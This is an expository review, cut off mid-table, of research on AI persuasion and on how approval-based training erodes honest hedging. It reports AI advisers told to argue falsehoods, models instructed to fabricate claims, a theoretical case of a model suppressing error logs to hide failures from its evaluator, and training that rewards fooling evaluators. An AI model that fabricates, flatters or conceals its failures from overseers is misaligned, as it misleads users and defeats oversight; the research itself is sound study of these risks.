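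Bauch and Foerster (2025), in *Strategic communication of narratives*, go further and assume that the audience knows exactly what the persuader wants. Suppose a politician knows how much of a fall in unemployment she caused, and voters know she wants the credit. She would claim too much if they believed whatever she said, so they discount her account. As a result, she can give only vague accounts that narrow down the possibilities without settling them. Whatever the truth is, she does worse than she would if voters ignored her motives. The voters sometimes do worse too, because their suspicion can block an account that would have helped both sides.

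Knowing an adviser's motive may not protect people much. In further versions of their study, Barron and Fries tried three ways of protecting investors, including telling them what their adviser stood to gain and asking them to form their own view of the record first. None of the three brought the average investor closer to the truth.

In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) had people choose between two index funds, one of which was strictly better. An AI chatbot that promoted the better fund increased correct choices by over 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund reduced them by almost 30. The chatbot had just as much influence when the researchers said it belonged to a bank and disclosed the bank's interest.

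### Who speaks first

*Causal Persuasion* (Burkovskaya and Starkov, 2026) shows that a false account can win even when chance plays no part and listeners are careful. The audience sees complete data on every factor that anyone has mentioned, so no account can win by fitting chance patterns in a short record. A careful listener accepts a causal claim only if the data rule out every rival account involving those factors.

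In one example, people with MBAs earn more, but only because ability and social skills lead people both to take the degree and to earn more. A business school draws an employee's attention to job experience, which raises pay but has no connection with who takes an MBA. If high pay led people to take the degree, experienced workers would take it more often because they earn more. Experienced workers don't take it more often, so the employee rules out that explanation and concludes that the degree must raise pay.

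Her mistake is to consider only the factors that someone has named, so her employer has to name every common cause of degrees and pay to correct it. If he mentions only ability, she will keep her belief, because social skills still link degrees to pay among equally able people. The school needed one extra factor to establish the false link, but the employer needs two to remove it and might need many more in real cases. In the model, however, nobody can persuade a careful listener that one thing causes another when the truth is the reverse.

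In this model the listener keeps an account until new data contradict it, which favours whoever speaks first. If the employer speaks before the school, he can tell her about a scholarship lottery, which affects who takes the degree but not what they earn. By similar reasoning, she concludes that high earners choose to take MBAs. This is also false, but it prevents the school from using its argument about experience. An honest adviser who speaks first and names both ability and social skills can block both false accounts.

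Burkovskaya and Starkov apply Schwartzstein and Sunderam's model several times in a row and argue that it favours whoever speaks last, because each new speaker can offer an account that fits the evidence slightly better. Schwartzstein and Sunderam also consider a version in which the first account changes what people believe before the second speaker begins. A prosecutor who goes first can then sometimes persuade jurors so thoroughly that no account from the defence will win them back. Whether it helps to speak first or last therefore depends on whether people have already absorbed the first account or are still comparing it with others. The investors in Barron and Fries's experiment saw both accounts at once, so we can't tell from their choices which effect is stronger.

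## When does the truth have an advantage?

When both sides may lie, the truth has done better in some experiments than in others. Costello and colleagues found no consistent advantage for true conclusions in average belief. In the quiz by Liu and colleagues, right answers were easier to argue for than wrong ones, after adjusting for how many answers each side could still change. Jones and colleagues offer a possible reason for the difference. In four experiments, they varied how reliable an adviser had been, whether people learned of its errors, and how sure people were of their own answers.

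### Learning which adviser to trust

Participants answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an AI adviser, which argued for whichever answer the researchers assigned and was allowed to lie. In the first four conversations, a helpful adviser always defended the right answer and an unhelpful one always defended the wrong answer. Some experiments also had a mixed adviser, which was right half the time. In the fifth conversation, the adviser always disagreed with the participant, which showed how much its earlier record affected its influence.

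Experiment 3, with 420 students, made this last test hard for the adviser. For each student, the researchers picked the question that the student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), so the adviser had to argue for a wrong answer. A random half of the students learned the correct answer after each discussion. Some students had no discussion and saw only a hint, a single message that named the adviser's answer without giving reasons. The table shows the percentage who gave up their right answer.

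| | Adviser right four times | Adviser wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| **Conversation, with feedback** | 67 | 21 |
| **Conversation, no feedback** | 38 | 48 |
| **Hint, with feedback** | 25 | 6 |
| **Hint, no feedback** | 19 | 16 |

When students got feedback, they relied far more on the adviser that had been right. Without feedback, four wrong answers in a row did not detectably reduce their reliance on the unhelpful adviser. The gap between 48% and 38% could be due to chance, so it does not show that people prefer an adviser who is always wrong.

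Every figure in the table, including the 67%, measures success in arguing for something false. After four confirmed right answers, students trusted the helpful adviser enough that two thirds of them gave up a correct answer they were almost certain of. Feedback therefore leads people to trust explainers who have been reliable, but it doesn't help them notice when a reliable one starts to mislead them. A dishonest explainer could exploit this by telling the truth when people can check and lying when they can't.

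People had even less protection against bad advice on questions they were unsure about. Experiments 1 and 2 tested each participant on the question they were least confident about, and the adviser was right about half the time. With feedback, the helpful adviser persuaded 95% of participants, the mixed one 80% and the unhelpful one 61%. Without feedback, each persuaded about 90%. If participants had switched answers at random, at a rate matching their own doubts, about 40% would have switched. Those who had watched the unhelpful adviser fail four times rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, yet most still took its advice.

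People also trusted the AI from the start. In Experiment 4, where everyone got feedback, GPT-5 won 83% of its first disagreements, while human advisers won 50%. By the last conversation, GPT-5 won 90% after a perfect record and 55% after a mixed one. The planned analysis found no reliable rise above the starting level, but a later comparison that matched true and false claims more closely found one, from 74% to 90%. For human advisers, a perfect record made no detectable difference (51% compared with 45%). Jones and colleagues suggest that human advisers often explained even right answers badly, which may have cancelled the credit they earned for them.

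### Knowing enough to resist

To measure the truth advantage fairly, Jones and colleagues looked at conversations in which the adviser's record didn't indicate whether it was right this time. In 677 such disagreements, AI advisers won 81% when they argued for the true answer and 71% when they argued for the false one. The gap depended heavily on how confident the participant had been. The table gives the success rates their statistical model predicts.

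| | Participant 50% confident | Participant 90% confident |
|---|---|---|
| **AI argues for the true answer** | 83% | 77% |
| **AI argues for the false answer** | 82% | 60% |
| **Truth advantage** | 1 point | 17 points |

Confidence made people who were right much harder to persuade, but it had little effect on people who were wrong. This is probably because people who are confident and right often know something that contradicts the false argument, since stubbornness alone should have protected both groups equally. For example, one question asked when a jar is half full if the sourdough starter in it doubles in size every day and fills it on day 10. The answer is day 9. Someone who worked this out, rather than guessing, can answer an argument for day 5 by pointing out that the jar would then be full on day 6. The researchers did not test this explanation directly, but when they told the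 AI to argue for day 5, it gave up in 54% of conversations.

This may be why Costello and colleagues found no consistent advantage for the truth. Their participants were all undecided, and Jones and colleagues would predict almost no advantage for the truth among undecided people. Liu's quiz takers, by contrast, could answer most of the questions correctly without help.

Confidence is still a poor guide to whether to resist persuasion. Jones and colleagues chose questions that people tend to get wrong, and 45% of the answers participants gave with at least 90% confidence were incorrect. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject did not resist persuasion any better. People who enjoy thinking hard were somewhat more resistant, but that result combines true and false arguments.

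True answers had an advantage only when the AI discussed them with students. In the first four rounds of Experiment 3, among students who got no feedback, the AI won 81% of disagreements when it argued for the true answer and 48% when it argued for the false one. With hints, the figures were 25% and 32%. Discussion therefore added 56 percentage points for true answers and 16 for false ones. Greater plausibility alone can't explain the advantage, because hints would then have favored true answers too. In the main experiment by Danry and colleagues, by contrast, reasons added more to the persuasiveness of wrong verdicts than of right ones. The difference may arise because their participants read a fixed text and could not question it.

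The comparison with hints was exploratory, and in students' first conversations the gap was only 65% to 59%. Oddly, students who resisted the unhelpful adviser's false arguments did not become warier of the adviser itself. They may have been sure enough to keep their answer but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

Part of the truth's advantage arose because the AI adviser sometimes gave up defending false answers. It abandoned its position in 8% of conversations in which it defended a false answer, and in only one of 1,467 in which it defended a true one. Without the conversations in which it gave up, the overall truth advantage falls just short of statistical significance, although the effect of confidence becomes stronger. Experiments 1 to 3 used GPT-4.5. Experiment 4 used GPT-5, which never gave up in 702 conversations, but the researchers had also dropped the questions that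 caused the most trouble.

More skilful persuaders may have less to gain from being right. In the last round of Experiment 4, human advisers won 65% of disagreements when arguing for true answers and 33% when arguing for false ones, a gap of 32 points. GPT-5 won 78% and 63%, a gap of 15 points. The difference between the two gaps could be due to chance. Some truths are also hard to defend. The repeating decimal 0.999… equals 1, but advisers did better when they argued that it doesn't.

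### Does falsehood itself persuade?

Being false might make a claim more persuasive, perhaps by making it more surprising or better suited to the listener. Or a false claim might persuade only because it sounds like information. The largest set of evidence comes from politics, where a position may be neither true nor false but the claims supporting it can be checked. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 AI models and 707 political positions. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation. An AI fact-checker with web access then rated the accuracy of 466,769 claims. On a sample of messages, its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

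The researchers gave the models different instructions, such as to tell stories, appeal to moral values or present facts and evidence. The instruction to use facts worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was told only to be as persuasive as it could. Across the instructions, the correlation between persuasion and the number of checkable claims in a conversation was 0.77, though the plausible range was very wide (0.09 to 0.99). Each extra claim was associated with another 0.30 points of persuasion. Differences in the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasion across all the experimental conditions.

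Methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. In one method, the AI drafted at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one that a reward model predicted would change the person's opinion most. The reward model was trained on 56,283 conversations. Another method trained the AI to imitate about 9,000 especially persuasive conversations. The table shows how these methods affected two open Llama models and how two versions of GPT-4o differed.

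| | Change in persuasion (points) | Change in share of accurate claims (points) |
|---|---|---|
| **Choosing replies with the reward model** | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| **Imitating persuasive conversations** | +0.3 (could be chance) | +4.9 |
| **GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024** | +3.5 | −12.5 |

The gain from the reward model was large relative to the Llama models' original effect of 7.3 points, and it made the smaller Llama model at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. The reward model selected replies only by how likely it predicted they were to change minds, with no instruction to favour false claims, yet the selected replies contained more claims and slightly less accurate ones. With commercial models, it added only 0.6 points to an average effect of 9.8, perhaps because their draft replies were too similar for the choice to matter much.

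People can hear more accurate claims even when a smaller share of the claims is accurate. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to use facts, it made more than 25 claims per conversation, of which about 62% were accurate. With other instructions, it made fewer than 10, of which 78% were accurate. The instruction to use facts therefore meant that people heard roughly 15 accurate claims instead of at most 8, but also about 10 inaccurate ones instead of 2.

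These results can't show whether the inaccurate claims caused any of the persuasion, because the total number of claims rose at the same time. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore told the larger Llama model to use fabricated information and compared the results with those from the usual instruction to use facts. The share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, but persuasion fell by 0.7 points, a drop that could easily be due to chance. The researchers read this as some evidence that inaccuracy was a by-product of persuasive methods and not the reason they worked.

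The test was weak because the instruction to fabricate raised the share of false claims by only 2.5 percentage points, or one more false claim in every two conversations of 20 claims each. The reported statistics imply that the instruction is unlikely to have raised persuasion by more than about 0.3 points, but so few extra false claims could hardly have done more unless each was far more persuasive than an ordinary claim. We cannot tell from this test what would happen if a model went from mostly true claims to mostly invented ones.

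A second analysis compared all the conditions, which differed much more in accuracy. After the researchers accounted for the total number of claims, conditions with more inaccurate claims were not significantly more persuasive in any of the three experiments. So there is no sign that a false claim persuades better than a true one.

But if false claims work about as well as true ones, they are still useful, because an explainer who runs out of true claims can invent false ones. This would also explain why the accuracy rule that Costello and colleagues tested mainly hurt the false side.

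Similarly, in the transcripts from Jones and colleagues, outright false statements did not predict whether the AI would win a disagreement, but flattery and misleading statements did. The result for misleading statements is uncertain because the labellers often disagreed about which statements were misleading. The effect of false statements was also hard to measure, because 94% of the conversations in which the AI defended a false answer contained at least one.

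### More claims than anyone can weigh

A later contest between AI and skilled human persuaders gives stronger evidence that the number of claims matters. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 56 competitive debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues and were paid to prepare for about eight hours. They moved people's opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI models moved them by 4.6 points more. Many of the debaters then practised against the AI and studied what it would have said in their place, but they were still 4.1 points less persuasive than the AI.

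The AI wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of about 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasion. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers could no longer detect an advantage for the AI.

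Counting only the accurate claims accounted for less of the difference (75%), which suggests that the inaccurate ones helped too. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to how much people felt their partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05). People also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

The researchers did not vary the number of claims alone. Slower, shorter messages also give people more time to think of objections, so the limits on the AI may have weakened it in more than one way. The data also don't show why more claims persuade more. Each claim might add a little, a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument a person finds convincing, or people might take a long list as a sign of a strong case.

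A rough calculation suggests how much less persuasive this could make an honest explainer. An increase from 12 claims to 37 was associated with 4.2 more points of persuasion. If the number of claims caused the whole difference, and each doubling had the same effect, then a doubling would add about 2.6 points. An honest explainer with 30 true claims would lose only about 1 point to a rival who invented another 10, while one with 5 true claims would lose about 4 points to the same rival. Honesty would then be a smaller disadvantage when there is more evidence to cite.

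### What makes honesty pay

There is direct evidence that prior knowledge favours the truth, but only among people who were already sure of the right answer. They had the least need of an explanation, since people mostly consult an adviser about things they don't know. In the 2026 contest, the AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew less about an issue and 5.4 points among those who knew more. This is weaker evidence because it doesn't compare true claims with false ones.

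The evidence for timely feedback is the strongest, because Experiment 3 assigned it at random. That feedback was also unusually good, because it came within moments, was always correct, and left no doubt about who had been wrong. A car owner may wait weeks to learn whether a repair has fixed a rattle, and if the rattle stops because the weather has warmed, she may credit the wrong mechanic.

A lasting reputation should discourage lying, but this is partly an inference. GPT-5 won 90% of its last disagreements after four confirmed right answers and 55% after two right and two wrong, so the two known errors lowered its success rate by 35 points. Suppose each known error lowers it by half that, 17.5 points, in every later conversation. A lie that raises the chance of success by 20 points then gains more than it loses if the explainer will meet the listener only once more, but not if they will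 meet twice. Without feedback, the lie doesn't reduce the explainer's later success, however often they meet. The advisers in these experiments couldn't choose which answer to defend, so the results show that known errors reduce influence, but they don't test whether the prospect of losing influence makes anyone more honest.

Warnings are an easier form of protection, but they don't clearly favour the truth. A listener who knows only that someone wants to persuade her has a reason to discount everything he tells her, including what is true. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested a short notice that language models can sound confident while being wrong or one-sided, and that someone may have told them to persuade. A stronger version also revealed which side the AI had instructions to take. That study and *Toward Meaningful Transparency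 for AI Chatbots* (2026) both found that warnings or disclosures of this kind can make an AI less persuasive. In Greubel and colleagues' index fund experiment, however, disclosing a bank's interest made no difference.

Quick checks would help more, because they can separate true claims from false ones. In experiments by Sah and colleagues, feedback made wrong advisers less influential than right ones, which is direct evidence that finding out the answer helps. Whether people would check the separate claims inside an explanation has to be inferred, because Jones and colleagues told participants not to look anything up. Even at one minute each, checking 37 claims would take more than twice as long as the typical 14-minute conversation in which the AI made them. Few listeners would do that work themselves, which is one reason to give it to an opponent in a debate, who gains by finding the false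 claims.

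## What happens to honest answers when human approval becomes the reward?

When a developer uses RLHF to train an AI model to diagnose car faults, the training directly increases only the approval that the reward model predicts. Answers become more correct or better liked only to the extent that this prediction tracks correctness or people's actual approval.

When raters can't check an answer and rely on signs such as confident wording (the confidence heuristic again), they can approve wrong answers and mark down correct ones. The ratings may not even reflect what the raters think. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) points out that raters may rely on superficial features when they are short of time, may have to choose when they are unsure, and may understand words such as "helpful" and "honest" differently.

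Predicted approval differs from real approval because the reward model estimates how people would rate answers unlike those it was trained on, and some of its estimates are too high. Training favors high-scoring answers, which include both answers people would like and answers the reward model overrates.

Nobody has to intend any deception for this to happen. The training makes high-scoring answers more probable, whatever earned them the score. *The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) compares the result to Frankfurt's bullshitter, who doesn't care about the truth. A model with no access to delivery records may still answer "three to five days" when asked when a parcel will arrive, because raters like definite answers. But truth does have some influence on the reward, contrary to DeVilling's claim, because raters recognise some errors. Training on approval can even make a model more accurate.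 In one test in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024), it raised accuracy on common-sense questions from 72% to 76%.

### How a small preference grows

Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. The training then maximises the average reward minus β times a measure of how much the model's answer probabilities have changed, so a smaller β allows larger changes. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the standard formula for the best possible result. The trained model gives each answer a probability proportional to:

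starting probability × exp(reward / β)

Here exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x.

Suppose the model can answer a question in two ways. A hedged, honest answer scores 0.60, and a confident answer without good support scores 0.75. The model starts out giving the honest answer 90% of the time, and β is 0.05. The weights after training are:

honest: 0.90 × exp(0.60 / 0.05) = 0.90 × exp(12)

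confident: 0.10 × exp(0.75 / 0.05) = 0.10 × exp(15)

The confident answer's multiplier is larger by a factor of exp(3), or about 20. The odds of nine to one in favour of honesty become nine to 20, so the model gives the honest answer about 31% of the time.

Meanwhile, the average reward rises from about 0.62 to 0.70, so a developer who looks only at the reward will think the model has improved. But the formula does not include correctness. If both answers name the same fault, the model is right as often as before, but its users hear about the doubt less often. If the confident answer names a different fault, the model may also be wrong more often.

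The result depends heavily on β:

| β | Honest answers after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 89% |
| 0.2 | 81% |
| 0.1 | 67% |
| 0.05 | 31% |
| 0.02 | 0.5% |

The effect of a given β depends on the scale of the rewards. Lamparth and colleagues note that multiplying every reward by ten is equivalent to dividing β by ten. The result also depends on the starting model. If it had been honest 99% of the time, it would still be honest 83% of the time after training with β at 0.05.

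A very slight preference among raters can produce such a change. Reward models usually learn from pairs of answers, and the difference between two scores then determines how likely a rater is to prefer one to the other. In that case, a difference of 0.15 means that raters choose the confident answer 54% of the time. Training then raises the model's rate of confident answers from 10% to 69%. The formula describes an ideal end point, though, and real training may stop well before reaching it.

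### When evaluators catch unsupported answers

Evaluators can reverse the result if they catch enough of the unsupported answers. Suppose they notice the lack of support with probability c and then give the confident answer a score of zero. Its average score becomes 0.75 × (1 − c), and with β still at 0.05 the results are:

| Chance of catching the answer | Average score of the confident answer | Honest answers after training |
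|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.75 | 31% |
| 10% | 0.675 | 67% |
| 20% | 0.60 | 90% |
| 30% | 0.525 | 98% |

At 20% the two answers score the same, so the training leaves the model as it was.

These figures assume that evaluators are equally likely to catch every unsupported answer. Suppose instead that they catch all unsupported answers on one question in five and none on the rest, and that the model can tell which questions are which. Evaluators would still catch 20% of unsupported answers if the model gave them equally often on every question. But the model would become almost perfectly honest on the questions evaluators can check and only 31% honest on the rest, or 45% overall. Evaluators therefore protect honesty better when the model cannot predict which unsupported answers they will catch.

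A developer can also penalize wrong answers more heavily. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) proposes a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. Answering then has a higher expected reward than "I don't know" only if the model's chance of being right is above λ / (1 + λ). When λ is 0, any chance of being right makes guessing the better choice. The threshold rises to 50% when λ is 1 and about 99% when λ is 100.

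This works as intended only if the grader recognises every wrong answer. Suppose the grader catches half of them and gives the others full marks. With λ at 1, a wrong answer then scores 0 on average, the same as "I don't know", so the model scores higher on average by answering whenever it has any chance of being right. The developer would have to raise λ to 3 to restore the 50% threshold.

### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

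Evaluators often see only a report of the model's work. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this case mathematically. In the paper's setup, an evaluator sees part of what happened, forms a belief about the rest, and tends to prefer whatever she believes went better. Training treats her choices as if she had seen everything, so it favours behaviour that looks good to her.

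How good a behaviour looks on average can be written as:

apparent value = true value + overestimation − underestimation

Overestimation is the average amount by which evaluators rate results above their true value, and underestimation is the average amount by which they rate them below it. Lang and colleagues define two failures by comparing a model's behaviour with the truly best behaviour:

- **Deceptive inflation:** the model's behaviour looks better than the best behaviour, and evaluators overestimate it more.
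- **Overjustification:** evaluators underestimate the model's behaviour less, but its true value is lower.

Overjustification can occur even when all the information is accurate. Lang and colleagues give the example of a PhD student who meets an adviser for an hour a week. A 15-minute summary of the past week's work would leave time to plan the next steps. The student instead spends the whole hour on the details, which gives the adviser a fuller picture but wastes the meeting.

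Lang and colleagues prove that at least one of these failures must occur if no behaviour both looks best and is best. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same observations and that training has unlimited comparisons. The result follows from the equation above, because the chosen behaviour looks better than the best one but is worth less, so either overestimation has risen or underestimation has fallen. The problem would disappear if evaluators knew exactly how the model tends to behave and reasoned perfectly, because they would then judge it correctly on average.

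In one example, a model installs graphics drivers and can then try to install CUDA, a second program. The evaluator sees only a log. Stopping after the drivers is worth 1 point, a successful CUDA installation brings the total to 11, and a visible failure brings it to −4. The model can also suppress error messages to hide a failure, but a hidden failure is worth −5 because the evaluator dislikes concealment.

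If a log mentions only the drivers, the model may have stopped or may have hidden a failure. An evaluator who thinks these equally likely values the log at −2 points, the average of 1 and −5. The evaluator values a visible failure at −4, so the training favours hiding failures, which is called deceptive inflation. This persists until the evaluator is at least 83% sure that the model behind such a log hid a failure.

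A more suspicious evaluator doesn't always help. Suppose the second installation has only a 10% chance of success. The model should stop after installing the drivers, because the attempt is worth −2.5 points on average. But an evaluator who is 90% sure that a short log hides a failure will value that log at −4.4 points, so the training favours a visible attempt that will probably fail, an example of overjustification.

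In another example, a successful installation leaves no trace in the log unless the model turns on detailed messages, which the evaluator finds annoying. Installing quietly is best, but it can never look better to her than skipping the installation, because a quiet success leaves the same log and a failed attempt may show an error. Training on her approval therefore produces a model that skips the installation if she is trusting, or one that turns on the detailed messages if she is doubtful.

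Explanations can go wrong in the same two ways. A model may leave out a check that failed, or add pages of detail to show how thorough it was. Evaluators who can see everything but have too little time to read it, like those in the study by Wen and colleagues, are in a similar position.

Lang and colleagues also simulated training that accounts for what the evaluator can see and believes. It found the best behaviour in three of four settings, though they attributed one of these successes to luck. Ordinary training found it in none. The method requires knowing the evaluator's beliefs, which can differ from person to person. Even perfect knowledge of them may not be enough, because feedback cannot show how differently the evaluator would value two outcomes that always look identical.

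### How reward models score hedges

*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), an early study of reward models, found that expressing doubt lowered an answer's score and expressing certainty did not raise it. The study gave an open-source reward model questions about capital cities, with answers worded to show different levels of confidence. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, compared with 0.82 for answers with strengthening words such as "I'm certain" and −1.86 for those with weakening words such as "I think".

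The human judgements behind this reward model showed a much milder version of the same pattern. In four datasets its developers used for training, weakening words appeared in 5.02% of the texts that raters rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. Strengthening words were also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95% against 2.72%). Raters were therefore biased against weak wording but did not favour strong wording.

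A model can sound confident just by leaving out hedges. In an experiment by Zhou and colleagues, people were willing to rely on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on statements that expressed certainty.

The reward model seems to have overestimated how much raters preferred plain statements. In pairwise comparisons, raters chose texts with weakening words about 9% less often than plain texts. But if the reward model's scores have their usual meaning, the 5.89-point gap between plain and weakened statements implies that raters would almost never choose the weakened one. This comparison is rough because the scores and ratings come from different texts, but it suggests that much of the penalty came from the reward model's predictions rather than from people's preferences.

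Leng and colleagues tested how reward models respond to numerical confidence by attaching either a high confidence score (7 to 10 out of 10) or a low one (0 to 3) to the same answers. The models consistently favoured the high score, whether or not raters had liked the answer. The datasets used to train reward models rarely include such scores, so this preference, too, may come more from the models' extrapolation than from raters' judgments.

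Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, found that the problem persists in newer reward models. They tested five on questions about mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, comparing "The answer is X" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X". An ideal reward model that can answer the question would rank the four possible answers in this order:

right and direct ≥ right and hedged ≥ wrong and hedged ≥ wrong and direct

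All five reward models generally scored a wrong answer higher when it was direct than when it was hedged. Averaged across the models and tests, the hedged version scored higher only 17% of the time. When the right answer was hedged and the wrong one was direct, the right answer scored higher less often, by an average of 22.6 percentage points.

The reward model that Zhou and colleagues had tested lost the least, 9.4 points, although it was by far the least accurate of the five on a general test of reward models. The other four lost between 22.6 and 30.6 points, so higher general accuracy did not bring fairer treatment of hedges.

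### Correcting the scores

Leng and colleagues tried two corrections. One gives the reward model further training, so that it favours high stated confidence on answers that raters chose and low confidence on answers that they rejected. The other removes the stated confidence, scores the answer alone, and then adds:

2 × (score − recent average score) × (confidence − 0.5)

For example, if the model stated 90% confidence, an answer that scores one point above average gains 0.8 points, and an answer one point below average loses 0.8 points.

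The table shows results for an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 that answered common-sense questions without writing out its reasoning. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that were right.

| Training | Calibration error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.208 | 71.8% |
| Ordinary approval training | 0.173 | 76.4% |
| The same, with stated confidence included in some scored answers | 0.222 | 77.5% |
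| Corrected reward model | 0.121 | 77.1% |
| Adjusted scores | 0.046 | 77.0% |

Ordinary training reduced this model's calibration error in nine of twelve comparisons, although Leng and colleagues describe it as harmful to calibration overall. In a second model, Mistral 7B, it mostly produced small increases in error. Training harmed calibration more clearly when some of the scored answers included confidence ratings, because it could then reward high ratings directly.

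Both corrections reduced the error without lowering accuracy, but they did not make the model's stated confidence a better guide to which answers were right. After ordinary training, the model stated more confidence in a randomly chosen right answer than in a wrong one about 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With adjusted scores, the figure was still 58%. The error therefore seems to have fallen mostly because the model's overall level of confidence became more suitable.

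Both corrections treat approval, or predicted approval, as a sign that an answer is good, without using the true answers. If a wrong answer fools the raters, both train the model to state it with more confidence.

Fein and colleagues correct the reward model without retraining it. A reward model turns each answer into a list of internal numbers and calculates the score from them. The researchers average these numbers separately over many hedged answers and over the same answers without hedges. The difference between the two averages is a direction that represents hedging. For each new answer, they remove the part of the internal numbers that lies along this direction before calculating the score.

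The table shows the results before and after the correction, averaged across the four sets of questions.

| Reward model | Hedged wrong answer beats direct wrong answer | Accuracy lost when the right answer is hedged |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (tested by Zhou and colleagues) | 34% → 46% | 9.4 → −3.6 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 5% → 60% | 30.6 → −1.5 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 13% → 64% | 23.1 → 1.8 points |
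| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 26% → 70% | 22.6 → 0.5 points |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 5% → 60% | 27.1 → 0.8 points |

The correction nearly removed the penalty on hedged right answers, and average accuracy on the general test stayed at 70.1%. But the reward models still scored the direct version of a wrong answer above the hedged version about 40% of the time. They mostly gave higher scores to direct wording on questions they could answer themselves and to hedged wording on questions they got wrong. This helps an honest model only to the extent that it and the reward model are unsure about the same questions.

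The method can also remove useful information, as happened with a similar correction for stated confidence. At full strength, the correction cut the correlation between correctness and the confidence label that Skywork-Llama-8B preferred, from 0.35 to 0.13, although it raised the same correlation for Skywork-Qwen-8B from 0.18 to 0.39.

Fein and colleagues did not train any language models with the corrected scores, so it is unclear how much more honestly such models would answer. Training with a biased reward model does not always make a language model overconfident. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model with the reward model Skywork-Llama-8B, which strongly penalises hedges, and the Llama model's stated confidence did not change. This may be because it seldom hedged before training, so there was little hedging to remove.

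The model did become overconfident when Lamparth and colleagues added a penalty for long answers. Its answers became shorter, as intended, but it also made more mistakes on open-ended factual questions. Reward models often favour long answers, so developers have good reason to use such a penalty. The researchers conclude that removing one bias can push training towards another, and that developers should check the trained model's confidence as well as the feature they meant to fix.

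### Hedges that deserve a lower score

A rater can be right to give a hedged answer a lower score. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) asked five language models 142 factual questions, each in a clear version and in one with a key detail missing. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%, so a rater who can't check the facts is right to think a hedged answer is less likely to be correct.

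This may explain some of the human bias that Zhou and colleagues found, because their datasets compare different answers, and the hedged ones may have been worse. It can't explain the results of Leng and colleagues or Fein and colleagues, who changed only how confidently the same answer was expressed. Even a rater's reasonable suspicion of hedged answers causes trouble once it becomes a reward, because the model can then raise its score by deleting the hedge without fixing the error.

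Many hedges are also a poor guide to which answers are wrong. In the study by Sadi and colleagues, 75.3% of wrong answers had no hedge, while 11.1% of right answers had one. The wording separated right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than chance (0.56 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). When a question lacked a key detail, the models often guessed what it meant, but their wrong answers were not detectably more likely to contain a hedge.

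Hedging a correct statement can make people less likely to accept it. In an experiment reported in *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), people worked with an AI that was sometimes wrong. When the researchers hedged all of the AI's incorrect statements and none of its correct ones, acceptance of the incorrect statements fell from 59% to 34%, and acceptance of the correct ones barely changed. When the hedges were based on the AI's own uncertainty, only 69% of them fell on errors. Acceptance of the hedged errors fell from 57% to 41%, a drop that could be due to chance, while acceptance of the hedged correct statements fell from 87% to 49%.

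If hedging were never penalised, a model could also protect its reward by hedging every claim. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), which describes a method for training models to write image captions, deals with this by penalising only frequent hedging. The model may use one hedge per 90 words without penalty, and each further hedge reduces the reward by about 10%. But the rule counts words such as "probably" and "about" without checking whether the doubt is justified. A 270-word caption for a blurred photograph would lose 39% of its reward for using eight hedges, even if all eight were honest.

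## What have models learned when trained for approval or persuasion?

A reward model that is biased against hedges rewards misleading answers, but this doesn't show that training will produce such answers or that people will believe them. Wen and colleagues directly tested both possibilities by having people judge a model's answers before and after RLHF.

In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a program to solve a problem. Thirty-five freelancers judged the answers, and ten students with Python experience judged the programs. The judges had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program, and earned more for judging correctly.

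The researchers trained the reading model twice, with a different reward model each time. One predicted how people judged arguments in this task. The other was more general and predicted the preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two AI models. There were too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so the researchers based the reward for programs on how evaluators had behaved in a pilot study. Those evaluators had checked each program with two or three simple tests, so the training rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem, out of an average of 34.

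The table shows the results. The false positive rate is how often evaluators accepted an output that was wrong.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rise in approval** | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
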